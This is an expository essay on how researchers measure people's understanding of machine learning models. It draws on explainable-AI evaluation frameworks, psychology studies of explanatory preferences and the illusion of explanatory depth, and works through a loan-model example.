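# The psychology of explanation and the measurement of human understanding of machine learning models

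## What measuring a person's understanding of a model involves

A machine learning model is a computer program that turns an input into an output and whose behaviour comes mostly from data. A bank can run a fitting procedure on the records of past borrowers to get a program that takes a new applicant's details and returns "approve" or "reject". The parts of the input that the program uses, such as income or missed payments, are its features. People also call a hand-written rule a model, and such a rule is convenient for experiments on understanding because the experimenter knows exactly what there is to understand.

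Neural networks are harder to interpret. A neural network consists of layers of small arithmetic units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by stored weights, adds up the products and passes on a transformed sum. Training adjusts the weights (the network's parameters) until the outputs fit the examples. A network that names the animal in a photograph may have millions of parameters, and few of them individually represent anything a person would recognise as a reason. A language model is a neural network, usually a far larger one, trained mainly to predict the next piece of a text. It produces answers, summaries or computer code piece by piece.

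An explanation is information that a person receives about why a model produced an output or how the model works in general. For a rejected loan, it might be one sentence about how far the applicant's income fell below the threshold. For a photograph, it is often a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the regions that contributed most to the output. Heatmaps are one form of feature attribution, which scores each part of the input by its contribution. An explanation can be wrong about the model. Its correctness, also called faithfulness or fidelity, is how accurately it reflects what determines the model's outputs.

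A correct explanation may not improve its reader's understanding of a model. *See What I Mean?* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes understandability, a property of the explanation that a designer can inspect and change, from understanding, a process inside the person who reads it. Measuring the explanation therefore cannot replace measuring the person's understanding.

### Why anyone wants to know

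Some of the demand for explanations comes from people who have to answer for decisions. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a literature review for a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, describes managers who can follow a simple statistical model and defend it to the executives who must approve it, but cannot do the same with a neural network. Demand also comes from people affected by decisions about loans, hiring, insurance and prison sentences. The review lists four complaints from the computer scientist Ed Felten: an algorithm may be secret, too complex for a layperson, unreasonable, or unjust. Mueller and colleagues expect explanation methods to help with complexity, but an owner who could explain an algorithm well may still keep it secret.

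*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) gives a more general answer. It argues that people need explanations when nobody can write down in full what a system ought to do. Many systems, such as postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance, need no explanation, because either their errors have no serious consequences or long use has given people grounds for trust. But engineers cannot list every situation in which a complex system might fail. A lender may want a "fair" model and be unable to turn fairness into a formula. A scientist wants knowledge, which is even harder to specify. In such cases, a person who understands the model can check it against requirements that were never formalized.

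That argument depends on the person actually understanding the model. A reviewer who wrongly believes she understands a loan model will approve it as confidently as one who does understand it, but she won't catch its errors. The bank may then be worse off than with no reviewer, because it thinks the model has been properly checked.

### With experts, with other people, or without people

In 2017, researchers had little agreement on how to tell whether a model was interpretable. Doshi-Velez and Kim found that they either showed that a system was useful in some application and concluded that it must be interpretable, or declared a class of models interpretable (short lists of rules, say) and looked for the best model within that class. They wrote that both approaches amounted to "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed sorting evaluations by who takes part and what the participants have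 to do, and this proposal is the natural starting point for the debate that followed.

Application-grounded evaluation has the intended users do the real task, or part of it. If the system is for doctors, doctors make diagnoses with it, and the researcher checks whether the explanations lead to better ones. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline, which is how much an explanation written by another human would have helped. This kind of evaluation is the closest to what people care about, but it is expensive. It is also a rather blunt measure of understanding, because good advice from the model can improve a doctor's diagnoses even if she has no idea where the advice comes from.

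Human-grounded evaluation still tests people but gives them a simpler task. Laypeople can take part, so researchers can recruit more participants for less money and control how hard the task is. Most experiments on understanding a model are of this kind, including the prediction tasks described below.

Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no people. The researcher computes a property of the model, such as its number of features or rules, and treats a low number as a sign that people could follow the model. Doshi-Velez and Kim allowed this once experiments with people had validated the measure, or when a method was immature or an experiment would be unethical. The need for validation is easy to forget, and a field can spend years minimising the number of rules in a model without testing whether fewer rules help people understand it.

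Most researchers have not followed the call for evidence from people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched the Scopus database with a professional librarian and found 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI. Of these, 253 had words in the title or abstract that suggested a test with people, and 128 had run one, or 0.7% of the total. The true share is probably a good deal higher, because the search included phrases such as "human evaluation" and "user feedback" but not "user study", a very common term for such tests. Suh and colleagues cite an earlier survey, by Nauta and colleagues, of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one in five had tested with users. They reply that even a tenfold error would only bring their own figure to 7%. Many of the papers that did test with people only asked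 participants whether they found the method explainable, yes or no, which brings back the problem Doshi-Velez and Kim started from.

### A construct and its proxies

Understanding, like intelligence or anxiety, is what psychologists call a construct, something researchers cannot observe directly and must infer from what people say and do. A person who understands a system is usually thought to have a mental model of it, an internal representation she can use to predict what the system will do, explain it or repair it. Experimenters cannot see the mental model, so they rely on proxies such as ticked boxes, written sentences and response times.

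Arvan, De Silva and colleagues (2026) study a related problem, how well programmers understand code. In *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies*, they describe a proxy as a task together with a measure. For example, if the task is to predict a program's output, the researcher can record either whether the answer is right or how long it took. These are two different proxies, and they may behave differently.

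A proxy is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure, and reliable if it gives consistent scores across items, occasions or scorers. A test can be reliable without being valid. In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) wrote a short questionnaire on how satisfied people are with an explanation. Its internal consistency was high, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86 (the statistic rises towards 1 as the answers to different items go together). This shows that the questionnaire measures one thing consistently, but because the items concern how well users feel they understand, it cannot show that the feeling is right.

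Hoffman and colleagues also distinguish two sorts of validity. Face validity means that the items look as if they measure the right thing. Construct validity is a stricter standard, which requires the items to fit a theory of the construct and cover its different facets, so somebody must first have said what those facets are. Wallach, Desai and Pangakis (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, complain that machine learning researchers tend to skip this step and go straight from a broad notion to an instrument. They are writing about evaluating AI systems, but the complaint applies equally to evaluating people's understanding. A researcher who goes straight from "understanding" to a ten-item quiz has defined understanding as whatever the quiz measures, probably without noticing.

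Arvan and colleagues show what checking validity takes. They needed an outside standard, so they asked five professional software engineers to rank eight short pieces of Java code from easiest to hardest to understand. Over three anonymous rounds the engineers saw one another's reasons and could revise their rankings. Then 44 students worked through the same eight pieces, which yielded 14 proxies, and the researchers correlated the ranking from each proxy with the engineers' ranking (1 means the same order, −1 the reverse). The time students took to predict the code's output came out best, at 0.86. Students' ratings of difficulty reached 0.64 and 0.50, depending on whether they rated the task or the code. Correct answers to questions about syntax, such as whether a certain variable appears in a condition, came out at −0.37. (The title says "reliability" for what is here called validity.)

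The study used only eight pieces of code, and only five of the 14 correlations reached statistical significance. It also ranks code by difficulty, averaged over students, rather than ranking students by how well they understood. When the researchers redid the analysis student by student, the correlations were lower and more scattered. Response time is an especially doubtful measure of a single person's understanding, since students sped up during the session without becoming less accurate. The result for syntax questions does carry over. Published studies had routinely used such questions, but any correlation they showed here was in the wrong direction.

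### What people can be asked to do

Suppose a loan model approves applicants who have no missed payments and an income of at least 30,000, and rejects everyone else. A researcher could test whether Anna understands the model in several ways.

The easiest way to measure a person's understanding of a model is to ask her to rate it. Self-rating captures perceived understanding, while all other methods try to measure demonstrated understanding, which is what she can show on a task with scorable answers. Some studies collect both from the same person. *On Behavioral Alignment of Model-Code and Human-Code Understandability via Behavioral Proxies* (2026) reuses data from Scalabrino and colleagues, whose 63 participants gave 444 evaluations of pieces of code. In each evaluation, they first said whether they had understood the code and then answered verification questions. Perceived and demonstrated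 understanding can differ. The 455 people whom Labarta and colleagues tested on heatmaps had a mean confidence of 73% and a mean accuracy of 51%.

Another way to measure understanding is to ask factual questions about the model, such as whether it uses the applicant's age or what the income threshold is. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026), a study of a tool for assessing fairness, lists factual, simulation and free-text questions as the types that researchers have developed to study mental models. It also warns that multiple-choice questions can overestimate understanding, because people recognise an answer they could not have produced, or guess.

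In forward simulation, Anna sees an applicant's details, usually with an explanation, and predicts the model's output. Doshi-Velez and Kim stress that the true answer is irrelevant. If the model rejects someone who would have repaid the loan, "reject" is the correct prediction. In counterfactual simulation, she also sees the output and has to say what change to the input would alter it, or whether a given change would. Suppose the model rejects an applicant with a missed payment and an income of 28,000, and Anna is asked whether a clean payment record would have got him the loan. If she has grasped only the payment condition, she can predict the original rejection correctly but will wrongly answer yes to this question, because the model would still reject him for his income.

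*Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) argues that being able to simulate a model does not imply understanding it, because a person can replicate a process step by step without understanding what lies behind it. A clerk with the loan rule printed on a card will predict every decision, but may have no idea why the bank chose 30,000 or what would go wrong if it kept that figure through ten years of inflation. Whether this matters depends on what the understanding is for. If the clerk's job is to tell applicants whether to apply, he understands enough. Correct predictions may also fail to show that a person has learned anything about this particular model. Anna may predict many decisions correctly because everybody knows that banks dislike missed payments.

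Asking Anna to state the rule avoids some of these problems. Hoffman and colleagues call this self-explanation or "teach-back", and it can reveal a wrong idea that correct predictions would hide. But someone has to grade the text, and people cannot always put what they know into words. Explaining something also teaches the person who explains it, so the test may improve Anna's understanding of the model, which complicates the measurement.

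Error-finding tasks come in two versions. In one, the researcher plants a mistake in an explanation of the model and sees whether the participant spots it. In the other, the participant has to notice when the model itself is wrong, which requires knowing something about lending as well as the model, so a failure could come from knowing too little about either.

Hoffman and colleagues recommend using more than one method, and they have evidence to support this. In a study by St-Cyr and Burns, people who drew adequate diagrams of a system were no better at predicting its behavior. Berry and Broadbent found that people could run a simulated industrial process well with a limited or even incorrect understanding of it. Mueller and colleagues suggest following a prediction task with an interview. None of these researchers explains what to conclude when the prediction score and the interview disagree.

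### What "objective" can mean

Researchers often call every measure except self-rating "objective". The word covers several claims, and a test can satisfy one of them and fail another.

Measuring a person's understanding of a model may mean scoring their answers against a known answer. Predictions of the loan model's output are easy to score this way, because anyone can run the model and check.

It may mean that the score does not depend on who does the scoring. Multiple-choice answers meet this standard, though they allow the guessing just mentioned. Free-text answers are harder to score consistently. In the study by Arvan and colleagues, pairs of graders marked students' summaries of code on a five-point scale. Their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.57, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. That is moderate, even though all the graders had practised on shared examples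 and settled a marking scheme together.

Or it may mean that the result does not depend on the choice of task, which is much harder to establish. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) describes construct validity as generalization across operationalizations, the different ways of turning a construct into something measurable. The paper is about research on large AI models, but the definition applies here too. An explanation that raises people's scores at predicting the loan model might not raise their scores at stating the rule or catching errors. If it doesn't, the claim "this explanation improves understanding" is neither true nor false until someone names the task.

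Forward simulation can give different results on the same task when the applicants differ, even though it seems the safest choice because it has known answers and needs no grader. Suppose Anna knows that the model rejects people with missed payments but has never noticed the income condition. She takes two tests of 100 applicants each.

| Applicants | Model's output | Anna's prediction | First test | Second test |
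|---|---|---|---|---|
| No missed payment, income at least 30,000 | approve | approve | 60 | 25 |
| No missed payment, income below 30,000 | reject | approve (wrong) | 10 | 25 |
| Missed payment, income at least 30,000 | reject | reject | 20 | 25 |
| Missed payment, income below 30,000 | reject | reject | 10 | 25 |

On the first test she gets 90 right. That sounds excellent until one notices that a person who knows nothing and always answers "approve" gets 60. A common remedy is to correct for this baseline, by dividing what she gained over it by what there was to gain:

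(90 − 60) / (100 − 60) = 0.75

On the second test Anna gets 75 right. The best constant answer, "reject", also gets 75, so her corrected score is (75 − 75) / (100 − 75) = 0. By this measure she has gone from a good understanding to none, although the model still has two conditions and she still knows one of them.

The choice of applicants can also produce a misleading ranking of two people. Ben knows the income condition but not the one about missed payments. On the first test he misjudges 20 applicants and Anna misjudges 10, so he gets 80 right and a corrected score of 0.5, compared with her 0.75. On the second test they both score zero. Each knows half the rule, and Anna scored higher on the first test only because missed payments were the more common reason for rejection in that batch. One could defend the ranking if that batch resembles the bank's real customers and the aim is to predict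 decisions about them, but it would then measure how useful each person's knowledge is at this bank rather than how much of the model they understand.

Short tests are also less reliable. If the researcher draws ten applicants at random from the first hundred, about one test in three will include nobody who fails on income alone, and Anna will get full marks on those tests.

The researcher would do better to report her results group by group. She got everything right in three of the groups and everything wrong in the fourth. That profile is the same on both tests, and it shows which condition she has missed. But the researcher could sort the applicants into these four groups only because he already knew the rule's conditions. Nobody has a list of such conditions for a neural network with millions of parameters, so whoever picks the test inputs has to guess which ones would expose a gap in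 a person's understanding.

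## Why satisfying explanations are not always informative

A researcher who cannot list the conditions inside a neural network may ask people how good they find an explanation of it instead of giving them the prediction task. Psychologists have found that such judgments depend partly on accuracy, but also on how many causes the explanation names and what vocabulary it uses. A writer can change the number of causes and the vocabulary without telling the reader anything more about the thing explained.

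### One disease or two

In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, Lombrozo (2007) asked students to act as doctors on an alien planet. An alien called Treda has sore minttels and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome causes both symptoms, Morad's disease causes only the sore minttels, and a Humel infection causes only the spots. Nothing else is known to cause either symptom. The students picked the most satisfying explanation from a list, and 96% chose Tritchet's syndrome over the combination of Morad's disease and a Humel infection.

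That could be simple arithmetic. If the three diseases are about equally common, and none of them affects most of the population, catching one is likelier than catching two. Indeed, 39% of the students who chose the single disease gave roughly this reason. So Lombrozo told another 144 students how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease. In one version, 50 had the disease that causes both symptoms, and 268 and 280 had the other two. If the diseases strike independently, the probabilities are:

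one disease: 50/750 ≈ 0.067

two diseases: 268/750 × 280/750 ≈ 0.133

The single disease and the pair of diseases would each always produce both symptoms, so only their prior probabilities need comparing, and the pair is twice as probable.

Each student saw one of eight sets of frequencies, with odds ranging from 15 to 1 in favour of the single disease to 10 to 1 against it. Fewer students chose the single disease as the odds turned against it, so they took the frequencies into account. But 71% chose it overall, as did 39% of those for whom the pair of diseases was ten times as probable.

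Lombrozo fitted a curve to these choices. Slightly simplified, it comes to

odds of choosing one disease ≈ 4 × (probability of one disease / probability of two)

If the group had used only the frequencies, the multiplier would be 1. A multiplier of 4 means that the group splits evenly when the two-disease explanation is about four times as probable as the simpler one, and prefers two diseases only above that ratio. The 95% confidence interval for the multiplier runs from 2.3 to 6. The students behaved as if they had given the simpler explanation a probability of about 79% before they saw any frequencies. This estimate is for the group as a whole. Each student made only one choice, so the experiment cannot show whether everyone leaned moderately towards simplicity or a few people ignored the frequencies altogether.

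In a third experiment, 108 students learned the frequencies by watching screens of aliens that tested positive or negative, chose an explanation, and then estimated how common each disease was. The disease that causes both symptoms affected about 7% of the aliens. When the pair of diseases was twice as probable as this single one, students who had chosen the single disease put its frequency at 19% on average, compared with 8% among those who had chosen the pair. When the pair was ten times as probable, the estimates were 29% and 10%, though that difference was not statistically significant on its own. Lombrozo argues that choosing the single disease distorted students' memory of its frequency, rather than the reverse, because they did not overestimate it when the simpler explanation was plausible. If the same happens with explanations of models, people who accept a satisfying one may misremember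 the cases that count against it.

### Is it wrong to prefer the simpler explanation?

Lombrozo's last experiment suggests that people use simplicity as a substitute for information they lack. In one version of the earlier task, where the pair of diseases was one and a half times as probable as the single disease, 61% of students chose the single disease. When Lombrozo repeated this version but also told participants how many aliens had each combination of diseases, only 17% did. Another group was not given these counts but was asked for the most likely explanation instead of the most satisfying one, and 46% chose the single disease. So the drop to 17% probably came from the information itself, and not just from a hint that the experimenter wanted an answer about probability.

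Simplicity is quite a reasonable substitute. A complicated hypothesis has more ways to fit accidents in the data, so it may predict new cases worse than a simpler one. Pacer and Lombrozo (2017), in *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, cite formal arguments that simplicity leads to more accurate inference, better predictions or more efficient learning. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022) consider whether people use simplicity to fill in probabilities they are unsure of. Someone who assumes that diseases are rare has good reason to expect one disease rather than two.

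The preference for simple explanations also varies with the problem. Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2018), in *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation*, accept that simpler explanations generally have a higher prior probability but note exceptions. In *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* (2019), 544 adults each compared a simple explanation with a complex one. They favoured simplicity most strongly when one or two causes had to account for two independent effects, as with Treda's symptoms. The preference was modest when either one cause or two causes together were enough to produce a single effect, and it reversed under a third arrangement.

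This defence is weaker for explanations of a machine learning model. Treda's doctor has to guess about nature, whereas a bank can run its loan model as often as it likes. If the model is a large neural network, nobody has grounds for expecting it to be simple. Suppose a reader prefers a sentence that gives one reason for a rejection to an accurate one that gives four. Her preference would be reasonable if she had nothing else to go on, but a researcher who treats it as a sign that she has understood the model is mostly measuring an expectation she had before she read anything about it.

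### Irrelevant neuroscience

*People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* (2018) lists earlier findings that people prefer explanations that are longer, include more causal factors, or add an empty label for the thing explained. These findings are in some tension with a preference for fewer causes, and which preference is stronger probably depends on the task.

*The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (Weisberg, Keil and colleagues, 2008) contains the best-known example of a worthless addition to an explanation. The researchers wrote good and bad explanations for 18 findings from psychology. One was the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to another person's point of view and so project their own knowledge onto others. The bad one was that people make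 more mistakes when they judge what others know, which merely restates the finding. The researchers also wrote a version of each explanation which added that brain scans point to frontal lobe circuitry known to be involved in self-knowledge. This only names a place in the brain where something relevant happens, so it adds nothing to the reason given.

Participants rated how satisfying the explanations were, and everybody rated the good ones above the bad ones. The addition of neuroscience affected the groups differently:

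| Group | Participants | Effect of the irrelevant neuroscience |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 81 | raised ratings of bad explanations |
| Students in a cognitive neuroscience class | 22 | raised ratings of bad explanations |
| Neuroscience experts | 48 | no help to bad explanations, and lower ratings for good ones |

The class evidently didn't protect its students, although the sample was only 22 people. The experts may have disliked the addition to the good explanations because they saw that it explained nothing.

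Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*, repeated the test online with 430 people, from school leavers to neuroscience professors. Irrelevant neuroscience again raised ratings of the explanations mainly among less expert participants. Unlike the original researchers, Väth and colleagues found no sign that the added neuroscience helped bad explanations more than good ones. They also cite Bennett and McLaughlin's meta-analysis of 60 experiments with about 13,800 participants, which found a mild but clear effect among laypeople.

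The ratings had other problems. On a scale from −3 to 3, good explanations averaged 0.89 and bad ones 0.20 in the online study, a small gap given that the bad ones explained nothing. Even some of the experienced academics gave bad explanations a 2 or a 3. Ratings also varied about as much between psychological findings as between good and bad explanations. In a classroom experiment with 887 biology and biochemistry students, which tested only one finding, the curse of knowledge, the good explanation scored highest without the neuroscience (0.83, compared with 0.28 with it, on a scale from −2 to 2). A researcher who had tested only that item would have concluded that neuroscience makes explanations less satisfying.

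### Does any technical detail work?

Brain pictures do not seem to cause the effect. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, cite several studies that found the effect without pictures, and one in which adding pictures to a text that already mentioned the brain did not increase it. Jargon is not the cause either, because in their own experiments a term such as "fMRI imaging" made an explanation no more appealing than "brain scans" did.

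The same three researchers then proposed that people like explanations that refer to smaller parts or more basic processes, such as neurons for thoughts or hormones for animal behaviour. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor (2016), in *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*, tested this idea in six fields, which they ranked from social science at the top, through psychology, neuroscience, biology and chemistry, to physics at the bottom. In one example, male anole lizards bob their heads when other males are nearby. The good explanation was that they are territorial and bob their heads as a threat. The reductive version added that aggressive behaviour goes with raised testosterone. Experts confirmed that such additions explained nothing further, and the researchers kept all versions within four words of one another so that length could not account for higher ratings.

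Each of 259 participants rated twelve explanations, one good and one bad from each of six fields, either all with the reductive addition or all without it. Explanations with the addition averaged 1.26 and those without it 1.04, again on a scale from −3 to 3. The difference between good and bad explanations was much larger, with good ones averaging 1.76 and bad ones 0.53. The addition raised average ratings in five of the fields, but when each field was considered separately, the difference was statistically significant only for psychology. In social science, explanations that brought in psychology averaged 0.90, lower than the 1.13 for those without it. Hopkins and colleagues suspect that people have a low opinion of explanations at the level of the person, and of psychology as a science.

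This extension has not held up well. FORRT's atlas of replications records one attempt to replicate *The seductive allure is a reductive allure* (Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor, 2016), a student project in which the effect of reductive detail did not reappear (p = 0.376). The effect of explanation quality also missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.062), so the project may have been a weak test. *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?* (Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence. It reports three preregistered experiments with materials similar, and in some cases identical, to the originals, none of which showed the effect. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the effect may be weaker than people thought, and possibly changing over time.

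So irrelevant neuroscience probably does make explanations of psychology a little more attractive to laypeople, but it is doubtful whether irrelevant detail does so in general. These experiments therefore don't support assuming that mentioning attention heads or hidden layers in an explanation of a machine learning model will impress readers the way mentioning the frontal lobe did in 2008. A researcher who suspects this effect in a particular explanation has to test for it.

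### What explaining does to the person who explains

All these participants judged explanations that somebody else had written. Producing one is a different activity, and it changes what people learn.

Williams and Lombrozo (2010), in *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization*, showed people eight alien robots, four called glorps and four called drents. Three of the glorps had square bodies and three of the drents had round ones, so a rule based on body shape sorted 75% of the robots correctly. A less obvious rule, based on feet, sorted all of them. Each robot's feet had a different shape, and people had to compare them to notice that all the glorps' feet were pointy and all the drents' feet were flat.

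Half of the 150 participants typed an explanation of why each robot might be a glorp or a drent, and the other half described each robot. The explainers were more likely to discover the rule about feet. Some of the test robots had new foot shapes, which distinguished people who had noticed that the feet were pointy from those who only remembered certain shapes. The describers remembered the details of individual robots better. In two further experiments, explainers were also more likely to find the rule than people who thought aloud or studied however they liked.

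Attention and speech are unlikely to account for the difference, because describing a robot also takes attention and thinking aloud also puts thoughts into words. Williams and Lombrozo draw their answer from some philosophical theories, which hold that explaining something means showing that it fits a general pattern. Anyone who tries to explain why a robot is a glorp therefore needs a pattern that covers it. Body shape does not account for two of the robots, which gives the explainer a reason to keep looking.

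If that is right, explaining should do harm when the pattern has exceptions. Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder (2013), in *The Hazards of Explanation*, tested this with 240 people and ten vehicles, each either a Dax or a Kez. Every vehicle had its own colour, a feature suited to a cold or a hot climate, such as treads or use on safaris, and three features that did not help tell the two kinds apart. Participants classified each vehicle, learned the right answer and then studied the vehicle for seven seconds, while either explaining why it might belong to its category or saying aloud whatever they were thinking. They repeated the whole set until they classified all ten correctly or had gone through it 15 times.

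For half the participants, climate sorted the vehicles perfectly. For the other half, it failed on two of the ten, and the researchers changed which two in every round, so memorising the colours was the dependable way to get a perfect score. In this second group, 52% of those who explained never got all ten right, compared with 25% of those who thought aloud. Later tests on single features showed the reason, which was that explainers were better at matching climate features to categories but worse at matching colours to them, whether or not the pattern had exceptions.

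A second experiment replaced the vehicles with ten people who gave to charity often or rarely. The comparison group knew that they would have to explain each person's behaviour later, so both groups had reason to expect that explanations existed. Explaining during study still led to more mistakes when the patterns had exceptions, but made no detectable difference when they had none. Williams and colleagues conclude that explaining leads people to favour broad patterns over particular cases, which can help or harm learning depending on what there is to learn.

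Teach-back may therefore harm a person's understanding of a model as well as improve it. Suppose the loan model makes an exception and approves applicants with a missed payment if they have banked with the lender for ten years. Anna studies twenty past decisions and explains each one aloud. Explaining may well help her find the income threshold sooner, but make her more likely to overlook the exception for long-standing customers. If she then takes a prediction test, her score partly reflects the effects of teach-back. A researcher who wants to know what the model's explanations taught her should give her the test before the teach-back, or compare her with people who did not do it.

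### Ratings, and rules learned from data

Satisfaction ratings reflect both whether an explanation is informative and whether it has other features readers like. In the study of six sciences, ratings depended mostly on whether the explanation explained anything, and style had a smaller effect. In the alien clinic study, the number of causes had a considerable effect. Asking more questions about satisfaction does not separate these influences, because a reader who likes short explanations will rate them highly on every question. People's ratings of their own understanding also often fall once they have to take a test.

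Researchers can test how much ratings depend on an explanation's content by adapting the circular explanations from these experiments. Some readers would get the real explanation for a rejected loan, while others would be told, at equal length, only that the applicant's details fell on the rejection side of the model's boundary. If both explanations get nearly the same ratings, the ratings carry little information about content. A large difference would show that readers can spot an empty explanation, but not that they can recognise a false one, because the bad explanations in these studies were empty rather than wrong about the mechanism.

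In *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases on interpretation of rule-based machine learning models*, Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz (2021) asked how findings of this kind might apply to people who read rules that a program has learned from data. They reviewed twenty cognitive biases and suggested ways to counter them. The review is best read as a list of hypotheses, because they drew on results from cognitive psychology and wrote that empirical studies in machine learning still had to follow.

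One of the twenty is the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two things together more probable than one of them alone. Lombrozo recalls a demonstration by Tversky and Kahneman in which people thought the United States more likely to break off relations with the Soviet Union when the story included a Soviet invasion of Poland. Adding the invasion made the story better but necessarily less probable. A reader of learned rules might likewise favour "applicants who have missed a payment and recently lost their job will default" over "applicants who have missed a payment will default" because the extra condition makes a good story.

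These findings do not transfer straightforwardly to learned rules. An extra condition makes a rule apply to fewer people, but its predictions about them may well be more accurate, so a reader who prefers the longer rule isn't necessarily making a mistake. The preference for simplicity is just as hard to transfer, because one disease and two diseases were competing explanations of Treda's case, whereas the conditions in a rule all have to hold together. A designer therefore cannot use Lombrozo's factor of four to work out how much accuracy readers would give up for a rule with one condition fewer. The two biases also conflict, because only the preference for simplicity favours the shorter rule. To find out which has more influence, an experimenter would have to show people learned rules of different lengths, and would also have to ask them to apply the rules as well as rate them to find out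 whether that influence affects understanding.

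## Rating one's own understanding: zippers and loan predictions

A researcher who wants to know whether Anna understands a loan model could ask how well she thinks she understands it, rather than what she thinks of the explanation. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published experiments that cast doubt on such answers. Participants rated how well they understood everyday devices, tried to explain them, and then rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil used the term "illusion of explanatory depth" for people's belief that they can explain how something works in more detail than they actually can.

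### Explaining a zipper

Gaviria and Corredor (2024) describe the procedure in *Understanding, fast and shallow*. Participants first learned to use a 7-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. Someone with a shallow understanding of a zipper might know that pulling the slider up closes it. Someone with a deep understanding would know that the slider's channel presses the two rows of teeth together at an angle, so that each tooth locks into the one opposite, and that a wedge inside the slider forces the teeth apart when it is pulled down.

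Participants then rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zippers and can openers. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step account of how the thing works, with each step causing the next. They also answered a question that required knowing the mechanism. For a zipper, the question could be why an old one sometimes opens again behind the slider. Finally, they read an expert's explanation. After each task, they rated their understanding again on the same scale.

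Gaviria and Corredor cite an effect size of 0.49 for two of the original studies, which means the average rating fell by about half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely ratings vary). If ratings followed a bell curve, a random rating from before the explanation would be higher than a random one from afterwards about 64% of the time. The drop is moderate, and the two sets of ratings overlap a great deal.

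Rozenblit and Keil checked whether any test makes people more modest by asking other participants about facts (such as the capitals of countries), procedures (such as cooking pasta) and the plots of films. According to Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, ratings did not fall for procedures and fell much less for facts and stories than for devices, so modesty after a test cannot account for the whole drop. People are overconfident about many things, including their memory, their financial decisions and their comprehension of texts, but they seem to be especially overconfident about mechanisms.

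In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) summarise four causes that Rozenblit and Keil proposed of people overrating their understanding. People overestimate how well they remember what they have seen, so someone who has looked at zippers all her life may remember the teeth much less clearly than she thinks. They also mistake knowing the names of a device's parts for knowing how the parts work together. They can easily tell whether they have named a capital city, but find it hard to tell when an explanation is complete. And most people rarely explain mechanisms, though they recall facts and tell stories every day.

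Later researchers found the illusion in many other groups and topics. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, found it in schoolchildren. Chromik and colleagues cite studies that found it for voting and mental disorders. Gaviria and Corredor add the consequences of government policies. They also describe a study in which graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own degree, but not everyday topics. Testing only experts may therefore not avoid the problem.

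The causes of the drop are less certain than the drop itself. Gaviria and Corredor had earlier found larger drops for topics that people felt they ought to know about. In their 2024 experiment, 262 students rated their understanding of events in their country's history, some of them under time pressure and while holding patterns and syllables in memory. Neither the social desirability of the knowledge nor the extra mental load directly affected the illusion. In exploratory analyses, students who did worse on the memory tasks showed a larger illusion, but another study would need to confirm this.

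### Drawing a bicycle

A fall in self-ratings shows that a person has changed her mind, but not which rating was more accurate. To find that out, a researcher needs a task with answers that can be scored.

Rebecca Lawson gave 81 people, most of whom rarely or never cycled, a sketch of a bicycle with parts missing. They rated their knowledge of how bicycles work from 1 to 7 and drew in the pedals, the chain and the rest of the frame. Then, in case they drew badly, they picked the correct frame, pedals and chain from sets of four pictures. Lawson counted only mistakes that would have severely impaired the bicycle, such as a frame that joined the two wheels and so made steering impossible, or a chain that ran round both wheels. In their drawings, 44% of people made at least one such mistake, and 40% did when choosing pictures.

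Lawson told a second group of 94 people beforehand that the task was about their understanding of pedals, chains and steering, and that wobbly lines did not matter. This group did worse, with 60% making a mistake in the drawing. Lawson attributed most of the difference to the group's larger share of women, who made more mistakes and reported less experience riding and repairing bicycles. Among 68 keen cyclists, only 9% made a mistake.

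The first two groups understood bicycles rather badly, yet their ratings hardly changed. The average went from 4.6 to 4.5 in one group and from 4.2 to 4.0 in the other, and neither drop was statistically significant. Many people had drawn a bicycle that could not work and evidently had not noticed. The keen cyclists' average went from 5.4 to 5.6. If Lawson had looked only for a drop in ratings, she might have concluded that the first two groups understood bicycles well.

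In all three groups, people who rated themselves higher tended to make fewer mistakes, with correlations between −0.35 and −0.43 for the ratings they gave before the task. Squaring these correlations shows that the ratings account for about 12% to 18% of the variation in mistakes. That may be enough to tell a large group of cyclists from a large group of non-cyclists, but one person's rating is a weak guide to how many mistakes that person will make.

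Most of these people could also ride a bicycle. Riding takes balance and practice, and a rider can see the pedals while she uses them, so she doesn't need to remember where the chain goes. Whether her bad drawing shows that she doesn't understand bicycles depends on what she needs the understanding for. The same was true of the clerk who had the loan rule printed on a card.

### Zippers, snow and the wording of the question

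In three preregistered studies, Meyers and colleagues (2023) found that trying to explain something led people to report knowing less about various phenomena, whatever they had tried to explain. For example, after trying to explain how a zipper works, people said they knew less about how snow forms. Their paper, *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, tested what researchers had assumed for two decades, that explaining a zipper lowers people's ratings of their own understanding because it exposes the gaps in what they know about zippers.

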